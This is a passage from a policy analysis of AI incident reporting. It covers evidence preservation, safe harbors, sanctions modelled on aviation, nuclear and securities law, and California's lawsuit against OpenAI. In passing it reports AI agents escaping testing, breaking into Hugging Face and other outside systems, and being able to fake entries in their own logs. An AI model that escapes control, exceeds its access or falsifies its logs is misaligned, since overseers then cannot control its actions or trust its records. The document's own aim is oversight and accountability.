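When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the crashed software service in early July, they also erased the agents' message board. They were fixing a fault and did not know what the messages meant. A duty to preserve evidence that starts when a company confirms an incident would have come too late to save the messages. The duty should start at the first sign of unauthorized activity and require the company to copy the affected system before repairing it.

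OpenAI handled the model itself better. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it, so investigators could in principle examine it again. Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. Tamper resistance is essential because agents can fake entries in their own logs. Developers have to keep the logs on a system the agents can't reach and store the logs' digital fingerprints outside the company.

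#### Who investigates

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over the summer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. According to METR (2026), OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps in the data.

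The investigators were independent, but they did not choose what to study. They examined events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Their report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost none of how the company responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the report but said that it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

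A regulator could avoid this by setting the scope itself once an incident passed a threshold, such as any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems. In 2024, Georgetown University's CSET proposed a permanent agency to find the root causes of AI incidents. There is again a precedent in aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without assigning legal liability. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so victims who sue must prove their case from the underlying facts.

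### The federal process

The federal government began building its own reporting channel after Anthropic's October disclosures. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and similar events, according to Hoefer. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the guidance on control incidents. The guidance defines near misses separately and provides channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

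Despite the word "must", no federal statute clearly requires companies to report such events, and a company that ignores the guidance breaks no rule. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Congress may change this through the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that includes incident reporting and independent audits but would override some state law.

California could give the federal standard some force before then. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard, which can be a "guidance document" as well as a statute, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, and need not require reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then failed to do so would violate the state Act. The October guidance has a much wider definition than SB 53, but it is voluntary, so it is doubtful that it counts as equivalent. Michael's process could settle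 the matter by adding firm deadlines.

### Limited immunity in aviation

A candid incident report contains the evidence an opponent in court would most want: what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer regards this as the main tension in the new federal system. Matias and Zhang (2026) likewise conclude in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reporting less burdensome and documenting conflicts of interest.

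Aviation regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

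NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares what it learns. In return for a report, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a license, although it may still record the violation. To qualify, the pilot must file within ten days and must not have committed another violation in the past five years. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident. The program has collected more than two million reports.

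That volume shows that limited immunity and a neutral recipient can attract many reports, but not how many crashes those reports prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Because pilots choose what to report, the reports also don't measure how often a given error occurs.

Two differences weaken the comparison between aviation and AI. NASA's program protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies, whose lawyers can decide what to disclose. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, while a report about a leading AI model could come from only a handful of developers. The closest AI equivalent would therefore let engineers report near misses to a neutral body and protect them from dismissal as well as penalties. State whistleblower rules cover only part of such a scheme.

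### What a safe harbor for AI would need

A safe harbor is a promise not to use a report to penalize whoever made it, provided the report meets stated conditions. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting framework. It also suggests that developers pay a bond in advance and recover it gradually by participating in good faith. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) is more skeptical and wants liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor.

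These positions are compatible if the protection is narrow. The table lists possible conditions, most adapted from aviation and the nine conditions for environmental self-disclosure.

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The developer gives notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and before an outsider exposes its role | Confessing only when caught |
| It files a full report within 30 days and corrects errors; protection covers only what it accurately disclosed | Vague reports that excuse everything |
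| It preserves logs, transcripts and the model from the first sign | Reports that nobody can check |
| It promptly tells anyone affected | Trading the victim's safety for secrecy |
| It fixes the cause before resuming similar tests | Paying for carelessness with paperwork |
| It gets no protection for deliberate or reckless conduct, for death or serious injury, or for repeating the same failure within two years | Routine immunity |
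| The state may not fine the reported breach or use the report as evidence, but may use the underlying records; victims may still sue | Hiding facts by putting them in a report |
| A body without enforcement powers receives the report | Fear of the recipient |

The environmental policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. The table leaves out this exclusion because lawmakers may also require developers to monitor their agents.

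#### Could companies buy immunity with reports?

A safe harbor that cancels fines but not damages can encourage developers to report incidents without making carelessness much less expensive. Suppose an incident does $20 million of damage to other companies and could bring a $50 million fine, and the chance of detection is 30%. Staying silent then costs the developer 30% of $70 million, or $21 million on average. If reporting cancels the fine but not the damages, it costs $20 million, so the developer reports and still pays almost as much for its carelessness. If reporting canceled the damages too, carelessness would cost nothing, and a developer could file a report after each break-in and continue as before.

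With the same figures and a 20% chance of detection, silence has an expected cost of only $14 million, so the developer stays quiet despite the offer. A separate fine of more than $30 million for hiding an incident would make reporting cheaper again. California can't impose a fine that large because its maximum is $1 million per violation. That limit also leaves it little to forgive, but it could usefully promise not to use the report as evidence.

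The events of 2026 suggest that developers would not easily meet these conditions for immunity. OpenAI would not qualify for the Medicare breach because it waited a month to report it. It would probably not qualify for the Hugging Face incident either, if what its staff saw in late May counts as a reasonable basis for belief. Anthropic might qualify for the visa applications, depending on how soon it told the government after noticing them. Immunity for the police tip would depend on whether the few days between late September and early October exceeded 72 hours.

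Such strict terms could also attract few reports, which is the best reason to begin with a pilot. Its managers could count how many incidents developers disclosed first and how many victims, employees or journalists revealed. If those other sources still revealed most of the serious incidents after two years, the state would have given up fines for information it would have received anyway.

Confidentiality would also need a limit. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's critique of a proposed AI incident-reporting system called SAFE, asks whom secrecy protects when users are still exposed to the failure. NASA's practice suggests keeping the reporter's identity confidential and publishing the lesson. With so few developers, readers will often guess which one was involved. A developer that objects could keep its trade secrets out of the published version, but it should not be able to withhold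 the failure.

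## Sanctions that could fit AI developers

A safe harbor gives a developer a reason to report a problem only if staying silent could leave it worse off. American law does little to penalize such silence, so legislators would have to borrow sanctions from elsewhere or invent them. Applying the patent, environmental and drug rules to one hypothetical case gives an idea of what each would achieve.

### A missing test, found three months later

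Suppose a developer runs twelve tests of whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. One result is worrying, but a member of the testing team thinks that test was faulty and leaves the result out of the report, and the company releases the model. Three months later, a compliance officer compares the report with the logs, finds the missing result and tells the chief executive, but nobody outside the company knows about it.

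The model earns $50 million a month and has a year of sales left. Repairing its safeguards would take it off the market for two months, at a cost of $100 million. The chief executive cares only about money and sees a 10% chance that the omission will come out if the company says nothing.

Under a rule like patent law's, a developer that deceived the regulator would lose the right to sell the model, and with it the remaining $600 million. Patent owners can correct the record before anyone accuses them. If a developer could do the same and pay only for the repair, correcting the record would still cost $100 million, while staying silent would carry a 10% chance of losing $600 million, or a loss of $60 million on average, so the developer would stay silent. It would probably also avoid being accused, because the accuser in patent law is usually a competitor that the owner has sued, and an AI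 developer seldom needs to sue anyone to sell access to a model.

A leniency rule like the EPA's would waive most of the fine for a company that confessed. If the full fine is $300 million, staying silent costs $40 million, which is 10% of the combined cost of the fine and the repair, while confessing still costs at least $100 million. The company might not qualify for the reduced fine. If the tester had good reason to suspect a violation, the EPA's 21-day deadline passed more than two months before the compliance officer found the result. Lawmakers who copied the rule could set a new deadline for companies that discover their own staff concealed a violation. If the company stayed silent, an inspector could find the missing test only by asking for the logs.

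To apply the drug rule, suppose the regulator approves models before release and the developer has three more awaiting approval, each worth $50 million a month. If the regulator stopped trusting the developer's data and suspended all three reviews for a year, the developer would lose $1.8 billion. Including the repair, silence now costs $190 million on average, so the developer reports the omission. Drug regulators can let a company correct an isolated, innocent mistake, so confessing should cost only the $100 million. But if the compliance officer had found five missing tests, the developer would be confessing to a pattern, which could itself trigger the suspension, and it would again have a reason to stay silent.

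| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence | Chance of exposure at which disclosure pays | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture, with a right to correct | $100 million | $60 million | Above 17% | A competitor that the developer sues |
| Leniency | $100 million | $40 million | Above 25% | An inspector who asks for the logs |
| Suspension of trust | $100 million | $190 million | Above 5% | Inspectors who routinely compare reports with raw records |
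| California's SB 53 | $100 million | $10 million | Above 99% | An employee who reports it |

The California row is based on the assumption that public pressure would force the repair once the result came out, since SB 53 would not. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the Act doesn't require a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

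Suspension works best here because the developer has so much awaiting approval. A start-up with one model would have far less to lose, and no American regulator approves AI models.

### The nuclear rule: complete and accurate

Regulators can only sanction a violation, and leaving out one test may not violate California law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a rule that covers such omissions. *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* requires whatever a reactor company gives the Commission, or has to keep on file, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This requirement makes no exception for honest mistakes. If it applied to AI developers, the report in the invented case would violate it as soon as the regulator received it.

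The rule also requires companies to volunteer information they have identified as significant for public health and safety. A similar rule for uranium enrichment, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the company two working days to do so. A company that stays silent violates that rule only if it had identified the information as significant, so a chief executive could avoid a breach by never classifying the missing result as significant. An AI law would do better to base the duty on what a reasonable person would have concluded, as Illinois does for incidents.

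Under the nuclear rule, a company is responsible for inaccurate information it gives the regulator, even if its staff deceived it. The Federal Register (2016) records a case in which a reactor operator knowingly signed forms that listed prescription drugs incorrectly. The company, which the operator had also deceived, broke the rule by passing the information on to the NRC. A regulator can make this rule less harsh by varying the fine with the degree of fault. If the rule excused companies that were deceived by their staff, a developer would benefit from asking its testers fewer questions.

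Such a rule could overwhelm a small agency with test logs, much as the threat of forfeiture led applicants to send patent examiners too many references. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining a complete report as one that has a line for every test the developer ran, planned or not. The company would keep the logs until an inspector asked for them. A small agency could read a table that short, and it is much easier to prove that a line is missing than that a paragraph is misleading.

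#### Davis-Besse

The hardest test of the nuclear rule was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted the NRC to let the reactor run past the end of the year. According to the later indictment, employees assured the agency that past inspections were good enough for the plant to continue safely until February or March. In March 2002 serious corrosion was found in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's enforcement notice, *EA-05-071*, describes a pattern of willfully inaccurate or incomplete documentation.

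The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. According to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), $5 million was for restarting and running the plant without dealing with the leak. Only $450,000 covered the other violations, which included giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. Yet the NRC (2006) later called the operator's failure to provide complete information central to the whole matter. If it was, the fine for it was low, and a rule that covers omissions also needs a penalty that reflects their seriousness.

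Criminal prosecutors got more from FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* describes a deferred prosecution agreement in which the company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The agreement came in January 2006, more than four years after the employees made them.

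The penalties did not make the parent company, FirstEnergy, candid. The trade magazine ENR reports that the federal energy regulator later fined FirstEnergy about $3.9 million. The company had claimed to have fully answered questions about its lobbying expenses, then admitted in a criminal case to paying more than $59 million to a political group. The two episodes involved different staff and subjects, so they are weak evidence about deterrence, but they are a reason not to rely on one large settlement.

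### Lying to the federal government

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie about a material fact, or to conceal one by a "trick, scheme, or device", in any matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. A company can't be imprisoned, but another federal statute lets courts fine it up to twice what it gained from the crime. If a court attributed three months of profit to the missing test, the maximum fine in the invented case would be $300 million.

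Prosecutors use Section 1001 fairly often. TRAC, a project that tracks federal enforcement, lists 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions for the first half of fiscal year 2026 in its table *18 USC Sec. 1001*. These totals cover all kinds of lies to all agencies, so they don't show how often a company's technical report leads to a charge.

Section 1001 has an odd result for AI developers. State law requires reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a false one would not ordinarily violate section 1001, because the office is a state body. A false report to a federal agency could, even though the developer had no duty to report anything. A developer's lawyers may well respond by advising it to volunteer less.

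The section also covers lies more readily than silence, because courts have generally treated concealment as a crime under it only where another law required disclosure. The chief executive who learns of the missing test and does nothing might therefore commit no federal offense. But if a federal agency asked whether the report covered every test, and the chief executive said yes knowing that it didn't, that would be a false statement. An agency with few staff could use this by asking every developer in writing each quarter whether it ran any test that is not in its report. The EU's AI Office could do the same.

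Prosecutors don't always charge the people the public might expect. At Davis-Besse, a grand jury indicted two former employees and a contractor. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* describes one of them, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, as the whistleblower. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reports that he had said managers rejected calls to clean the reactor. The people who write a report may be easier to prosecute than those who benefit from it, because the writers leave the clearest evidence of what they knew and the others may leave almost none.

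### A signature from the top

One answer to that problem is to require a named executive to sign the report, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for listed companies. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the violation was willful.

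The evidence that signatures make reports more honest is thin. In summer 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not the executives signed. Hirtle, in a 2006 study of 42 bank holding companies under the same order, found share price gains, which suggests that a signature may reassure investors when accounts are hard to judge from outside. Both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the accounts had become more accurate. Congress also tightened auditing rules at about the same time, so later improvements are hard to credit to the signatures.

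The phrase "to their knowledge" also means executives can escape liability by denying they knew that what they certified was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

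An AI developer's certificate would therefore need to cover facts that an executive can check, since nobody can honestly swear that a model is safe. These could include that the list of tests is complete, that the logs exist, and that the head of each testing team has confirmed this in writing. Many listed companies already collect such internal confirmations before their executives sign. In the invented case, the tester would have had to either sign a false statement or raise the doubts about the twelfth test with a manager. The manager could then have reported the result along with those doubts.

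The person who signs the report should have the power to stop a release. Otherwise the company could make its head of safety take the blame for other people's decisions. The law should also protect an executive who signs in good faith, later learns of an omission and corrects it within a few days. Without that protection, the person best placed to correct the report would have a personal reason to keep quiet.

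States could adopt certification without waiting for Congress. If California required the signature under penalty of perjury, a deliberate lie to its emergency office would become a crime under state law. New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports under the RAISE Act. It already makes the top executives of banks and insurers sign a yearly statement either certifying that the company materially complied with its cybersecurity rules or acknowledging that it did not.

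### What a government could take away

No American developer needs a licence to release a model. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the idea has since lost ground. The same analysis finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes another strict measure, the requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

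Governments have sometimes found substitutes. In September 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices" (MLex, 2025). They had influence because OpenAI needed a favorable outcome from the review. That influence ends with the review, and attorneys general don't have it over a developer that no charity controls.

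**Suspending a release** comes closest to reversing what a developer gains by hiding a bad result, which is months of sales. Because the developer loses sales during the pause, the penalty grows with the value of the model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The US government has also shown that it can limit a release without a licensing law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But it acted for national security reasons, not because anyone had filed a false report.

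A pause also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, and it comes too late for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A pause would be easier to defend if it ended as soon as an outside body had repeated the omitted test and checked the fix. That would also give the developer a reason to cooperate.

**Fines scaled to turnover** can be imposed without a licensing system, but turnover may not reflect what a developer stands to gain from a violation. A young company with a turnover of $600 million may have raised many billions from investors, yet a fine of 3% of turnover would be only $18 million. Federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gain from an offence. Capping fines at that amount or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, would work for both established companies and new ones.

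**Loss of government contracts** is already possible because federal agencies can exclude a contractor they no longer consider trustworthy, generally for up to three years and sometimes without a conviction. But the sanction has little effect on a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and an agency that depends on one company's model will look for an exemption, as the FDA did with scarce drugs. Officials might also use the sanction to punish a company over unrelated disputes. Requiring a court or an independent body to find a report false first would reduce that risk.

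**A presumption that past reports are unreliable** adapts the drug regulator's policy to an agency that doesn't approve products. After finding a serious omission, the agency would announce that it no longer relied on the developer's earlier reports. Customers and insurers could take that announcement into account. Until an outside reviewer had checked the reports, the developer would be ineligible for leniency, and in any lawsuit it would have to prove that its statements were honest and reasonable.

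The reviewer needn't check every report. Suppose four of a developer's 40 test reports are false. A reviewer who picks ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one false report, and one who picks 20 has a 95% chance. The agency could charge the developer for the review. It should probably begin with reports by the same team and widen the search if it finds more false ones, because one tester's mistake is weak evidence about hundreds of others. The presumption would still be a mild sanction for a developer whose customers don't care what the agency thinks.

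### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The complaint's cover page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, which are older and more general than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53 itself. In February, Fortune had suggested that a watchdog's accusation against OpenAI might become the first test of SB 53.

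The choice has practical advantages. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). California courts treat a practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Bonta's lawyers can therefore avoid SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also don't have to show that a statement concerned a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes. Because the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 too.

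The disadvantage is that the penalty for each violation is small. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. For the penalties to match a $100 million gain, the state would need to prove 20,000 violations by both entities. That is possible, since in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants, where the trial judge had counted misleading communications one by one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and asks for an injunction, which may matter more than the penalties. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state seeks court-ordered changes to the company's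 practices. A judge could require outside checks in such an order, much as Ranbaxy's consent decree did.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Both allegations compare what OpenAI said with what it did, and Hospira used a similar comparison to defeat Belcher's patent. OpenAI could answer that general assurances about safety are too vague to deceive anyone. If a court accepted that defense, developers would have another reason to make only vague promises.

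Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had replied to the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question staff under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. The state might eventually find the missing test in the invented case this way, but it would first need a reason to look. In OpenAI's case, it had one because Hugging Face had noticed the attack.

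OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. That contradicts the complaint, and a court can settle the dispute by looking at what OpenAI handed over. The objection about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

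The state's most quoted figure, more than 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI's own admission, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

The case has barely begun, and the allegations remain unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), from 23 November, reports only that Bonta had defended the suit in a newsletter, accusing the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". Florida's experience suggests that a fight over procedure may come first. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June under general consumer law and other claims, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has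 been trying to keep that case away from a state jury. A state may have to prove what an executive knew to hold that person responsible for a misleading statement, and a signed certificate would settle part of that question in advance.

### Federal pre-emption and compelled speech

General laws may also outlast laws written for AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025, and Barmann notes that a comprehensive federal bill is still pending.

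A federal law that replaced SB 53 might strengthen the sanctions for lying. Reports would go to a federal agency, so section 1001 would apply to them, and a deliberate falsehood could lead to prison. The reporting requirements would then matter even more, because if Congress copied SB 53's requirement for a "summary" without the nuclear rule's requirement for completeness, a developer could still leave out the twelfth test and argue that it had said nothing false.

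Developers can also argue that a duty to disclose violates their freedom of speech. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI is asking a federal court to block enforcement permanently, according to the National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). The suit doesn't concern SB 53, but a developer could make similar arguments against almost any duty to report.

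How well these sanctions would work depends on what the state requires developers to disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring a developer to say whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is open to the same objection. The number of tests it ran, their dates and their scores are facts, and letting developers file them confidentially would also address much of the complaint about trade secrets. A ban on lying in such a filing would be easier still to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.
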